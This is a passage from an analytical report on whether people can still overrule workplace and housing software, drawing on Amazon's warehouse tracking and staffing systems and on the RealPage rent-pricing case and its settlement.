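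Workers need to understand a system's settings to bargain over them. ETUC wants employers to disclose what data a system uses, who can see it and which jobs it affects, and to pay for outside experts to assess the system. Employers would also have to carry out an impact assessment with workers' representatives before introducing the system, and repeat it regularly.

Aloisi and De Stefano distinguish bargaining from consultation because workers who hear about a system shortly before its installation have no real influence on it. But in an experiment they cite, the OECD found that consulting workers in three German firms improved job quality without losing the technology's productivity gains. This suggests that employers need not fear workers' involvement, but three firms are a small sample, and the experiment does not show what happens when workers can refuse.

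Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed to" as "capable of", so the rule covers most software that logs who did what and when. The council also has a say in when shifts begin and end. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Each side appoints an equal number of members, and a neutral chair can break a tie.

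A January 2024 ruling by the Hamburg Labour Court shows a limit of this power. The court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT, because they used private accounts that the employer could not see into and so could not use to monitor them. Software that assigns tasks or scores performance usually does give the employer records it could use for monitoring. But many small firms have no works council, because their employees have never elected one.

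Tenants seldom have anything comparable. Sweden comes closest, because landlords there negotiate most rents with tenants' organisations, and a tenant who thinks a rent is unreasonable can take it to a regional tribunal. A Swedish landlord could use pricing software to prepare an opening offer, but the software could not set a negotiated rent by itself.

### Whether people think human review is fair

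Organisations sometimes defend human review by saying that people consider it fairer. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested this at Delft University of Technology with a scenario based on an Amsterdam system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They began by interviewing 21 people who let out their homes to tourists. Twenty judged the decision-maker's integrity by the basis for the decision and wanted to know which rule the owner had broken. One asked how the size of an apartment and a neighbour's complaint could prove that the owner was letting it illegally.

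In the main study, 223 people recruited online each read one of eight versions of the scenario. In half of them, software alone decided whether to send the owner a warning, while in the rest it flagged the property and a civil servant decided. The versions also varied in whether the software applied rules or calculated a probability, and whether it used public registers or camera footage.

Participants rated the civil servant and software together as more capable and more benevolent than software alone. On a scale from −3 to 3, average benevolence was −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without. Both ratings are negative, perhaps because people cannot switch to a different city government. In an exploratory analysis, including the civil servant raised perceived fairness by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect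 of its own on perceived integrity.

Earlier studies had mostly found no such preference for human involvement. Yurrita and colleagues suggest this is because the humans in those studies only monitored the software, whereas the civil servant in their study made the final decision. If so, people care about what role a human has, not just whether one is involved.

However, the participants judged a description, so they could not see whether the civil servant ever disagreed with the software. The study also did not measure how many wrong warnings she would have stopped. A city would probably receive similar ratings if it described someone who approves every warning as the decision-maker.

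### Objections to relying on appeals and representatives

If few people appeal, an appeals procedure can miss most errors even when most appeals succeed. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong. If 10% of the people wronged appeal and 80% of them win, the appeals correct 40 errors and leave the other 92% in place. A supervisor who checked every case and caught only a third of the errors would correct about 167.

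Representatives can use a few workers' appeals to get errors corrected for many others. The European Parliament recommends that workers or their representatives be able to request a review of a whole system when they have good reason to suspect a fault. Suppose 25 of the 40 successful appeals involve the same broken scanner, which caused 300 of the errors. If the employer corrects all 300, the number of corrected errors rises from 40 to 315. Tribune describes a real case in which an error in Amazon's leave system led to incorrect pay at as many as 179 American warehouses. A single underpayment may not be worth a dispute to one worker, but a union can raise the problem for everyone affected.

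Appeals also tend to come after the harm. Notice and suspension help with dismissals and evictions, which can be delayed. They help much less when a landlord can let a flat to somebody else the next day. Rejected applicants may not even learn whom to challenge, as the Arroyo family's dispute over tenant screening illustrates.

Applicants also often lack a representative. Works councils and tenants' associations answer to current workers and tenants, who may not want the same things as newcomers. Even among current workers, a majority might accept a pace that older or disabled colleagues cannot keep up with. The Parliament would have employers tell job applicants about automated systems when they apply, and would give labour inspectorates and equality bodies a role in supervision. A public body with access to the records could look for wrongful rejections without waiting for a complaint. Housing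 applicants would need a similar body, since the Parliament's recommendations cover only work.

### When workers' own power can replace a supervisor's override

Drivers for apps such as Uber and Amazon Flex often have no human manager to appeal to, according to *Between the Algorithm and a Hard Place* (Enriquez, 2023), which draws on interviews with them. When the app sends them down a hazardous road, they can leave the route and risk a penalty, or follow it and pay for any damage to their cars. Enriquez reports that most workers in similar automated jobs lost their jobs for disobeying "optimized" instructions, although the article gives no figures. These drivers are affected by the app's decisions and are also the only people who can override them. They need a right to leave the route for safety reasons without a penalty, and an independent person to hear any dispute about it afterwards.

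Workers can also bargain over a quota or a pay formula instead of asking a shift manager to override it, because the manager usually has no authority over either.

In other cases the two work better together. A supervisor can correct an obvious mistake in minutes, while a tribunal may take weeks. An appeal can make it safer for her to act, because her manager has less reason to blame her if a change ordered by an outside panel turns out badly. She may also learn from the worker's evidence what the software failed to record.

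Appeals and negotiations cannot stop a train that is already heading for an obstacle. At that point passengers depend on whoever can apply the brakes, but passenger and staff representatives could have a say beforehand in how many people are on duty to do it.

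## Warehouses: what happens when managers overrule the software

Unlike many other supervisors, a manager on a warehouse floor can see a jammed conveyor or a struggling new worker herself, and she rarely has to act within seconds. Warehouses are therefore a good place to test whether supervisors keep their authority to overrule software once they use it regularly.

Most of the evidence is about Amazon, because journalists have obtained internal documents about several of its systems. One tracks how fast each person works and issues warnings. Others recommend how many people each part of a building needs. Amazon has said that managers can overrule both kinds of system.

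### Automatic warnings and dismissals

In 2019 The Verge, an American news site, obtained documents about how Amazon tracked productivity. According to Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers*, the system tracked each worker's rate and automatically issued warnings or terminations, though Amazon said that supervisors could override the process. *Amazon workers are supervised by AI*, an article on fba.help, a blog for Amazon sellers, adds that the system could warn or dismiss workers without a supervisor's intervention. It also repeats a Business Insider figure of more than 300 dismissals in one year at a Baltimore warehouse, but this is third-hand and gives only a rough idea of the scale.

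To cancel an automatic warning, a supervisor has to learn about it and find out why the worker was slow. One of Amazon's measures was "time off task", which counts pauses in work. If the record contains only the length of a pause, a worker who waited for a mechanic looks the same as one who wandered off, and only somebody who was there can tell them apart.

Amazon's statement establishes that supervisors had nominal power to override the software, but the Baltimore figure does not show whether they used it. There would be 300 dismissals if the software proposed 310 and supervisors cancelled 10, an override rate of about 3%, or if it proposed 600 and they cancelled 300, a rate of 50%. The figure also does not show how many dismissals were based on a faulty record. To find out, an investigator would need records of both the cancelled warnings and the dismissals that went ahead, and would have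 to check a sample of each against other evidence.

### How Amazon judges its managers

The managers who could excuse a slow worker are also responsible for speeding workers up. In a December 2024 report, the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions says Amazon requires workers to complete each task within a set "takt time" and to limit their idle time. According to the committee, Amazon requires low-level managers to audit warehouse workers, and it creates a culture of fear by disciplining people for moving too slowly.

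Managers face pressure too. getAbstract's *Inside the Life of an Amazon Warehouse Manager* summarises a Business Insider article for which reporters asked nine current and former managers about a December 2020 internal memo. Amazon pressed managers to meet unrealistic targets, then raised the targets when managers met them. Daily performance meetings often ended in confrontation and tears. A manager in this position has little reason to excuse slow work and some reason to keep more people in her area than she needs, since extra workers help her meet her targets.

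A manager may also not know a worker well enough to judge an excuse. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that a manager in a logistics warehouse supervised about 10 workers in 2012, and that the industry's ratio of frontline workers to supervisors had almost doubled by 2020. BFI4, Amazon's flagship warehouse near Seattle, had 3,500 workers and 110 salaried managers, or about 32 workers for each manager. Talking to each of them for ten minutes a week would take a manager more than five hours. Maju Kuruvilla, a former Amazon engineering executive, said the company had noticed that some bosses became little more than "faces behind laptops". A former shift supervisor in Oregon, who had hundreds of people under him, said he had wanted to get to know them but had spent his days scrambling. Amazon said such experiences were not typical.

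It is also unclear what rate managers have to enforce. Irizarry Aponte reports in *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse* that New York's Labor Department opened an investigation in November 2026 into JFK8, a unionised Amazon warehouse with about 6,000 workers. State law requires employers to give warehouse workers their quotas in writing. One worker complained that supervisors had demanded 150 units an hour on the shipping dock, while managers called 250 the "new normal" in messages to each other. The worker also said that nobody had ever given staff a number in writing. Amazon replied that it complies with the law and does not use fixed quotas. The department has not published any findings.

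If the complaint is accurate, someone who handles 200 units an hour meets the rate that supervisors mention but misses the one in the managers' messages. A manager could use this vagueness to go easy on that worker without overriding anything, or to issue a warning that the worker would have no written standard to challenge. Small delays also matter, since at 250 units an hour each item takes 14.4 seconds, and two more seconds per item lowers the rate to about 220. Bloomberg Businessweek describes swings of a second or two that decided whether a worker received praise or a warning.

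### When Amazon feared running out of workers

Hirschman's distinction between leaving and complaining suggests that an employer will apply its rules more gently when it fears that workers will leave. A labour shortage during the pandemic offers a rough test. Michael Garrigan, an entry-level manager at Amazon warehouses in Phoenix from 2020 to early 2022, told the news site Recode that Amazon had been so worried about losing people that it "rolled back all the policies" managers had to enforce (quoted in Fortune, 2022). Managers joked that it did not matter what they wrote workers up for, because human resources would cancel the write-up. He said it was almost impossible to get fired.

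On this account, human resources, a department above the floor managers, had the practical power to override warnings. Floor managers still wrote the warnings, and human resources reversed them to keep the building staffed. This helped the workers but gave the managers no more authority. A manager who thought a warning was unjust could count on it being cancelled only because the company was cancelling nearly all of them.

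Workers were already leaving in large numbers before the shortage. A 2021 *New York Times* investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found that before the pandemic Amazon lost about 3% of its hourly workers each week, or roughly 150% a year, almost double the rate in retail and logistics. The reports of automatic dismissals also date from before the pandemic, so high turnover alone evidently did not make Amazon lenient. Difficulty finding replacements probably mattered more, and some executives had begun to worry about it.

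High turnover also does not prove that workers can easily afford to leave. Turnover includes dismissed workers, and a person who resigns because she cannot stand the pace may still struggle to pay her rent.

Garrigan's account is one man's recollection of one city during a pandemic, when many employers changed their attendance rules for other reasons. Amazon could test it by comparing warehouses that had the same rules but where workers were scarce in some places and plentiful in others. If being able to quit protects workers, human resources should have cancelled a larger share of the write-ups where workers were scarce. That share should also have fallen when applicants returned, because Amazon had granted the leniency for its own reasons and could withdraw it.

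Automation could also reduce this protection. A 25% rise in warehouse productivity, the goal for 2024, would let Amazon handle the same volume with 20% fewer workers. A report cited by Fortune concluded that this would only slightly delay the labour crisis, presumably because volumes were also growing.

### AutoFlow and the instruction not to intervene

Amazon warehouse managers decide many times a day whether to overrule the software's staffing recommendations. They used to rely on Excel and their own judgement to work out how many people each station needed. From about 2014, Amazon flew its spreadsheet experts from warehouses around the country to Seattle, where engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that early versions proposed putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

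In the spring of 2019, executives told the managers of BFI4 to rely on AutoFlow, which updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, but they were mostly supposed to leave it alone. Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, recalled the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". He believed his team would have done better than the software and found the instruction hard to accept.

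His managers had the information to spot bad recommendations and, with 15 minutes between updates, probably had the time. They could still formally override the software, but their employer did not let them do so freely.

The instruction was meant to make the software's mistakes visible to its engineers. If managers quietly fix every bad recommendation, the building runs well, but the engineers may never learn which recommendations were bad. When managers leave the mistakes in place, though, somebody has to put up with them in the meantime. At first, AutoFlow overreacted to modest changes in demand, sending workers to new stations and ordering them back a couple of hours later, which wasted Amazon's time and the workers' effort.

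Shobe said the software improved, and Amazon later moved the troubleshooting from each warehouse to an office in Tempe, Arizona, where staff could watch several buildings at once. The staff there can notice a fault that occurs in all of the buildings, but they cannot walk over to a station to see why its workers have stopped.

The improvement is weak evidence that managers had to refrain from overriding AutoFlow. Shobe had risen to run the whole warehouse by the time he spoke, and Bloomberg Businessweek gives no error rates from before or after. AutoFlow might have improved as quickly if managers had overridden it and recorded why, much as Alibaba's packing software improved while packers could still deviate from it.

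### The staffing software of 2026

By 2026 Amazon was testing newer tools. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, recounts a July Business Insider report based on internal documents and Slack messages. DOPLERS works out staffing plans, Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving people between areas of a building, and Right Link Station automatically records when support staff check in.

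Amazon's Full Facility Load Balancing system recalculates about every three minutes, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*. It is meant to reduce the time people spend at stations that have temporarily run out of work. According to Shopifreaks, Amazon's documents projected that the system could save nearly 7 million working hours and $193 million a year, which comes to about $28 an hour. Amazon has described the savings as theoretical while testing continues.

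With the shorter interval, a manager can check a smaller share of the recommendations. AutoFlow produced 40 sets in a ten-hour shift, while a system that recalculates every three minutes produces 200. If a proper check takes two minutes per set, checking them all takes 80 minutes for AutoFlow and 6 hours 40 minutes for the faster system. A manager with other duties can only follow or overrule the faster system by default, or check a few of its recommendations.

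Frequent recalculation can also make the recommendations worse, because chance has a proportionally larger effect on counts over shorter intervals. If packages arrive independently at an average of 100 a minute, a 15-minute count averages 1,500 and typically varies by about 39, or 2.6%. A three-minute count averages 300 and typically varies by about 17, or 5.8%. Software that used only the latest count would react to this larger variation. Amazon's system also uses forecasts, which should dampen the effect.

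Even so, managers complained that it overreacted to short lulls, as AutoFlow had done seven years earlier. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* describes recommendations to remove staff even though work could pick up again within minutes. Other managers wrote that the software took people away from urgent areas or stopped them from reassigning idle workers. Some workers could not receive new tasks while the systems synchronised. One manager reported that automatic staffing changes left packages circulating through the building that workers should have processed on the first pass, and asked for the system to stay off until engineers had fixed it.

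#### How managers got around it

Some managers ignored the recommendations. Others asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls, or wanted the head of each warehouse to have the power to do so. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, in which the software imposed its staffing levels, one manager asked for it to be turned off at once and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to disable it temporarily.

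In this exchange, the manager had enough influence to get what she wanted before giving a reason, which few supervisors in this field could expect. But she could not stop the software herself, so it would have kept moving her staff if the product manager had been asleep or in a meeting.

Amazon also acknowledges in its documents that managers at some warehouses assigned too many people, exploited loopholes and edited time records to hide working hours. Like the Polish clerks who secretly worked around their algorithm, these managers may have expected trouble if they disagreed openly, and they may also have had something to hide. IT之家 reports that some wanted to keep extra people to protect the productivity of their own areas, while others thought the work required more people than the software allowed.

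A manager can make a decision that is sensible for her own area but harms the warehouse as a whole. Suppose one worker adds 20 packages an hour in her area and would add 60 in the next. Moving him raises the warehouse's output by 40 packages an hour but lowers the figure her superiors look at by 20. She has a reason to keep him even when the software is right to move him.

Editing the time records can also distort the data Amazon uses to judge its software. If ten people process 2,000 packages an hour but the records show only eight people, each appears to process 250 instead of 200. Software trained on those records could recommend eight people the next day, and the manager would need to hide two people again.

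#### Henry and Henrietta

One manager asked in Slack whether the software understood that Henry, who was six foot three and weighed 250 pounds, was far better at "chasing" than 67-year-old Henrietta, who was under five feet tall and weighed less than 100 pounds. HuffPost's Spanish version takes this to mean chasing packages. The manager had a fair point, because a system that treats workers as interchangeable can send someone to a job she cannot do safely.

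But the manager also sorted the two workers by age and size. If Henrietta can do the job and he keeps her away from it because she is 67, he may be discriminating against her. Neither worker appears to have had a say in the decision. A manager who asked Henrietta what she could lift would have better grounds for overruling the software than one who guessed from her appearance.

Managers did not always overrule the software to help workers. Keeping more people in an area may give each of them a moment to rest, and some of the idle hours Amazon hopes to save are probably the only slack in the shift. For the manager, that rest may be a side effect of protecting her own target.

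#### Amazon's reply and its plans for enforcement

Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of its report was wrong. The company said that it was testing the technology at a small number of American warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions and that the software gave them better information. It said the quotations came partly from an early planning document with isolated observations from the pilot, and that the Slack channel included only a few managers and existed to collect feedback. It also said the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

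The reply is a good reason not to assume that most Amazon managers were resisting the software. Nobody has published an override rate, and a channel for reporting faults will contain complaints. But the reply does not show what Amazon intended to do next, because a company can give managers the final decision during a pilot while planning to restrict that power afterwards. Dagens PS reports that Amazon plans to bring the load-balancing system to all its robotic distribution centres in North America during 2026, although the company has said its plans may change.

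One internal Amazon document states that recommendations are necessary but not sufficient, because manual changes and old habits weaken even the best models unless the recommendations are enforced. Another, which Shopifreaks quotes, reads "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026". Amazon planned to limit how far managers could depart from a recommendation and, according to newmoney's *Amazon*, to track every deviation. In August, BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* still described the stricter controls as a plan.

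The managers in these reports therefore had a practical override in 2026, at least when enforcement was off. They knew what was happening on the floor and had time to act on it. None of the accounts mentions Amazon punishing a manager for disagreeing, though the hidden hours suggest that some managers did not feel entirely safe. Because managers used this power, Amazon planned to remove it. The documents present the overrides mainly as proof that advice alone does not change behaviour, but some of them might equally have been proof that the advice was bad.

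Tracking deviations would leave managers the formal power to overrule the software but make it riskier to use, so a manager would need to be more confident before she acts. A limit on deviations stops her however certain she is. If the software recommends 40 people for an area and managers may depart from this by up to 10%, she can choose any number from 36 to 44. If a breakdown on another line means she needs 50, she will be six short.

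Amazon also listed fewer manual interventions by managers among its measures of success for 2026. A team that has to reduce this number will find it easier to block overrides than to fix the forecasts.

Shopifreaks notes that it is hard to get managers to trust software's decisions while still holding them accountable for the results. Under hard enforcement, a manager could miss her target because the software had reassigned her staff, and still have to explain the failure at the daily meeting. That would put her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

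### What would show whether the managers were right

According to one of the documents, Amazon cannot meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing it. This is partly true, because when a manager overrides the software, Amazon cannot see what the software's choice would have achieved. But if Amazon enforces that choice, it cannot find out whether the manager's would have worked better.

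Amazon could compare results with and without overrides by enforcing the software's recommendations in some randomly chosen shifts and allowing overrides in the others. It would have to assign whole buildings or whole shifts to one rule or the other, because if it compared two departments in the same building, a worker whom the software moved from one to the other would affect the results of both. Managers in the shifts without overrides would still need a way to stop the software in an emergency, and Amazon would have to count how often they used it.

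In both groups, managers should write down how many people they would have chosen and why, before they learn how the shift turned out. Amazon could then compare their reasons with later events. For a supposed lull, it would mainly need to check how long the lull lasted. Suppose ten workers have nothing to do and walking to another station takes five minutes each way. Moving them there and back takes 100 minutes of working time. If the lull lasts six minutes, leaving them where they are wastes only 60 minutes, so the manager was right to keep them. If it lasts half an hour, leaving them wastes 300 minutes, so the software was right to move them, provided they had useful work at the other station.

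Such a comparison requires accurate records of where people worked. Amazon would need to promise not to punish managers for reporting extra staff, or some would keep hiding hours and make the overrides look more productive than they were. It would also need to count packages that went round the building more than once and trucks that left late. Otherwise, a staffing cut that saved hours in one area but caused delays in another would look like a success.

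Saved hours would still not show whether the overrides were good for the workers. To find out, Amazon would have to record how often people changed stations, whether they missed breaks and how many were injured, and ask them which shifts they could sustain. Injuries would take the longest to assess. At a hypothetical rate of 6 injuries a year per 100 workers, a building with 3,500 workers would record about 16 in four weeks. If enforcement raised the rate by 20%, there would be about three more, which could easily be due to chance. A short pilot could therefore show that the software saved labour long before it could show whether injuries had increased.

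## Rent setting: when refusing takes more work than accepting

Amazon planned to limit how far its managers could depart from the software's staffing recommendations. RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, let property managers refuse any recommendation. But according to the US government, the company made refusing much more work than accepting. The dispute is about whether a manager can still overrule the software in practice if she can accept its rent with a click but has to argue for a different one in writing.

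The federal government and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. The amended complaint (Department of Justice, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, 2025) alleges that RealPage collected confidential data from competing landlords, such as the rents in signed leases, and used it to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage settled with the federal government before trial, so no court has decided whether the complaint's description of its software is accurate.

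This case is about competition rather than how landlords treat their staff, but whether managers can refuse still matters, because a tenant has less to gain from moving if competing landlords all follow the same software. Exit, in Hirschman's sense, then protects tenants poorly. RealPage estimates that it has at least 80% of the market for such software. According to the complaint, five or fewer landlords manage more than half of the apartments in each of 595 American zip codes.

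### A property manager's morning

Two RealPage products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, recommend a rent every day for each floor plan (a group of similar flats in a building). The recommendation affects people about to sign or renew a lease, while tenants in the middle of a lease usually keep their current rent.

According to the complaint, the property manager has until 9:30 a.m. to review the day's recommendations. For each floor plan, she can accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or choose another price. She can accept several or all of the recommendations at once, but she has to refuse them one by one. Keeping the previous day's rent counts as a refusal, so it takes more work than accepting a recommended change.

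Under RealPage's instructions, a property manager must justify each refusal of a recommended rent with a specific business reason that the model cannot take into account, such as nearby construction or renovations in the building. Preferring another price is not enough. The model presumably has no data on a tenant who has just lost her job, but sparing her an increase would hardly count as a business reason unless it also helped the landlord's income.

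A RealPage employee called a pricing adviser then reads the manager's reason for refusing. The adviser approves the prices they agree on within an hour of the manager's review. If the adviser disagrees with a refusal, the dispute goes to the landlord's regional manager, who is usually the first manager's superior. Some landlords employ their own revenue managers instead, but RealPage trains them for several days and they must pass a written exam.

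Suppose the building has 12 floor plans and the manager starts her review at 9:00. Accepting all 12 recommendations takes about a minute. If each refusal takes five minutes to write up, she can refuse only six before the deadline, even if she disagrees with all 12. She may have to write the same reasons again the next day. One client complained to RealPage that the design seemed to make it hard to do anything but accept.

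The landlord has more freedom than the property manager. It chose the software, it can change the settings, and its regional manager can overrule the adviser in a dispute. RealPage could therefore be right that landlords set their own rents, even if the property manager, who knows the building best, rarely gets the rent she wants.

### Auto-accept

With auto-accept on, nobody reviews recommended rents that fall within the set limits. According to the complaint, the default limits are a change of 3% a day and 8% a week. Landlords could change these limits or switch the feature off.

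With an advertised rent of $2,000, the daily limit allows a rise of $60 on the first day. A second rise of 3% brings the rent to about $2,122, and the weekly limit, if measured from the start of the week, stops it at $2,160. The limits slow increases but don't cap the rent, so after four weeks at the maximum pace it would be about $2,721, without anyone having approved any of the increases. A landlord who charged that much might find no tenants.

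When a recommendation falls outside the limits, auto-accept normally leaves the decision to a person. Partial auto-accept instead applies as much of the change as the limit permits. In the complaint's example, the limit is 4% and the recommended increase is 5%, so the rent rises by 4%. A rent of $2,000 would go up to $2,080 instead of $2,100. If the software still recommends $2,100 the next morning, the remaining $20 takes effect because it is less than 1%, unless the weekly limit prevents it. The 4% limit would then have delayed an unusually large increase by one day without bringing it to anyone's attention.

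In internal guidance quoted in the complaint, RealPage told staff to confirm that auto-accept was on when a new client joined. According to the training material, the company hoped to build enough trust that clients would let auto-accept run with very wide limits. If a landlord did not want the feature, RealPage trained its advisers to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%, so that it accepted no changes. An adviser then only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limits.

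Landlords also compared their settings. The complaint alleges that in January 2018, Greystar's director of revenue management told her counterpart at Willow Bridge, a competitor, which daily and weekly limits Greystar used.

### What the acceptance figures show

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan is within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords accepted an average of 40–50% of the recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. According to the complaint, nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

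RealPage can argue from the 40–50% acceptance rate that landlords refuse at least half of its recommendations, which would be surprising if refusing were impractical. The government can cite the 85% figure to argue that refusals seldom move the rent far from the software's recommendation. One RealPage employee thought the gap between the recommended and final rents measured the software's influence better than the acceptance rate did.

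However, a small gap between the recommended rent and the final rent does not prove that the software influenced the manager. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000, the software recommends $2,030 and the manager keeps $2,000. She has refused the whole increase, yet her price is within 1.5% of the recommendation. If the software never recommended a daily change of more than 3%, a manager who always kept yesterday's rent would be within 5% of every recommendation.

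A large gap between recommended and final rents does not prove that landlords set rents independently either. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for the enforcement of competition law, imagines software that recommends an arbitrary 20% increase to every landlord in a market. Each landlord expects its competitors to receive similar advice, so each can safely raise its rents by 10%. For a flat that cost $2,000 a month, the software would recommend $2,400 and the landlord would charge $2,200. The tenant would pay $200 a month more, but even the complaint's widest measure would not count this rent, because it is more than 8% below the recommendation.

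Daily acceptance figures also don't show how rent changes over time. If a manager accepts a 2% increase on ten mornings and rejects a 2% increase on ten others, keeping the previous day's rent, her acceptance rate is 50%, but the rent has gone up by about 22%.

Even a manager who has time to refuse a recommendation may not control the final rent, because the software adjusts the rents of individual flats after she has decided the rent for their floor plan. If many leases are due to end in twelve months, for example, it makes a new twelve-month lease more expensive than one for eleven or thirteen months, so that fewer flats become vacant at once. The complaint alleges that this adjustment can only raise prices, and that it uses data from competitors under a setting RealPage strongly recommends. If so, a landlord using that setting would charge rents influenced by competitors' data even if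 it overrode every recommendation.

### RealPage's case for disciplined pricing

RealPage has denied breaking the law and says landlords are free to reject its recommendations. It argues that people often price flats badly. In a passage that the complaint quotes against it, RealPage says its software helps landlords in a weak market curb the instincts to cut rents dramatically or to leave them unchanged while a building loses tenants. Curbing the second instinct would presumably mean lowering the rent, so the software need not always make flats more expensive. But in the same passage RealPage promises to pursue every opportunity to raise the price, even in a falling market.

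A landlord can have good reasons to limit departures from the recommended rent. A leasing agent who earns commission on each lease benefits from rents low enough to fill the building quickly, and a manager might offer her friends a discount. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment at a car parts retailer, merchants' overrides reduced profitability on average. If a manager has to explain a discount, her superior can tell a favour from a fair reduction, such as one for a flat next to a building site.

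This is an argument for asking managers for reasons, but not for asking only those who refuse. A landlord could follow the advice in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* to ask for reasons either way, for example by requiring a short note on a random sample of decisions, including acceptances. The landlord could also let managers refuse in bulk. Refusing would then take no more work than accepting.

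The pricing adviser who checks the manager's decisions works for the company that sells the recommendations. The complaint alleges that in at least 683 zip codes, a single adviser was responsible for buildings managed by different landlords. A landlord that wants an independent check on its managers could use an auditor who has no stake in how often they accept the recommendations.

According to the complaint, one client valued the adviser's role because it stopped property managers from acting on their emotions. If a manager feels sympathy for a tenant facing a rent increase of $200 a month, stopping the manager from acting on it may help the landlord's income at the tenant's expense.

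### The settlement

RealPage and the federal government proposed a settlement in November 2025, without any admission by the company. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) deals with auto-accept and refusals as follows:

| Practice alleged in the complaint | Proposed judgment |
|---|---|
| Auto-accept has default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week | The user must set the limits individually |
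| Refusing takes more work than accepting | The software may not prohibit, discourage or impede refusals in any way |
| Advisers press landlords to accept | RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting, or its own staff for getting them to accept |
| Managers must justify each refusal in writing | Landlords may still keep records of the reasons for refusals |

The rule on auto-accept is a modest change. Landlords could already alter the default limits, and a landlord who now enters 3% and 8% will get the same result as before. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the rule inconsistently. It says in one passage that the software must require landlords to set the limits, but in another that the software need only let them, which it already did.

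The rule on refusals could matter more. It seems to forbid RealPage from demanding a written reason for each refusal, and arguably requires it to let managers refuse in bulk. But the rule binds only RealPage, so landlords can still put pressure on their own staff by asking managers to justify every refusal, storing the reasons in RealPage's software and having the regional manager read them. Pricing advisers may also keep discussing rents and settings with individual landlords if they use only public data or that landlord's own data.

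Much of the pressure to accept the software's rent could remain after the settlement, as the formula from the opening section shows. A manager overrides only if her confidence that the software is wrong exceeds (L + c) / (B + L), where B is her gain from a correct override, L her loss from a mistaken one and c the effort of overriding. If refusing takes one click and nobody asks about it, the illustrative figures from that section (B = 10, L = 10 and c = 1) give a threshold of 0.55. If writing and defending a reason raises c to 4, and a dispute in front of her superior raises L to 20, the threshold rises to 24/30, or 0.80. If the settlement brings c back to 1 but her superior still reads the record of refusals, L stays at 20 and the threshold falls only to 21/30, or 0.70, which reverses less than half of the increase.

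The settlement also stops the software, with limited exceptions, from using competitors' confidential data when it calculates a recommendation. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and not from active leases. The American Antitrust Institute doubts that this is enough, because RealPage could recommend inflated rents to every landlord without using any confidential data. The institute asked the government to keep tracking rents and to reopen the case if they stay above the competitive level.

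#### Approval and monitoring

An interim order required RealPage to comply with the proposed settlement's terms while the judge considered them. The Department of Justice's *Response to Public Comments* (2026) concerns eight comments on the proposal. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government told the court the settlement fully resolved the problem. A federal judge then approved it, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 19 May 2026). A July filing about the landlord Willow Bridge (Department of Justice, 2026) refers to the judgment as entered. The judgment covers only the federal government's claims, and WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina was continuing its own case.

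The judgment provides for a monitor, whom the government selects and RealPage pays, to check compliance for three years. The monitor can inspect the software's code and interview RealPage's staff. RealPage may not retaliate against its employees or anyone else for giving the monitor information. If a property manager reported that her employer punishes refusals, the judgment would protect her from retaliation by RealPage but not by her employer.

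The monitor reports to the government every year. The government cannot share these reports with outsiders except in legal proceedings or where the law requires it, so tenants may never learn whether managers refuse more often than before.

Later settlements with landlords leave that question open too. A judge approved Greystar's settlement with the federal government in March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). In June, a judge approved a $7 million settlement between LivCor, another landlord, and nine states (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*). The Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026) covers LivCor's separate federal settlement. It is easy to confuse with the notice about RealPage because both have the same title and reprint the same complaint.

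Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a class action by renters. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the class consists of people who paid rent in buildings with a licence for RealPage's rent-pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025. Class membership does not depend on whether the manager accepted the recommended rent, so the size of the payments does not measure how much the software influenced the manager's decision. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

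### Comparing managers before and after the redesign

The simplest test of the redesign, comparing how often managers refused recommendations before and after it, would not by itself show whether refusing had become easier, because RealPage had the same 180 days to remove the obstacles to refusing and to stop using competitors' data. Refusals might rise because refusing was easier or because the recommendations were worse without the data.

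A landlord could tell these explanations apart by using the record-keeping that the judgment still allows. It would require a written reason for every refusal in a randomly chosen half of its buildings and let managers in the other half refuse with one click. All the buildings would use the same version of the software, with auto-accept switched off. Before seeing a recommendation, each manager would write down the rent she would charge, and her superiors could not see these estimates.

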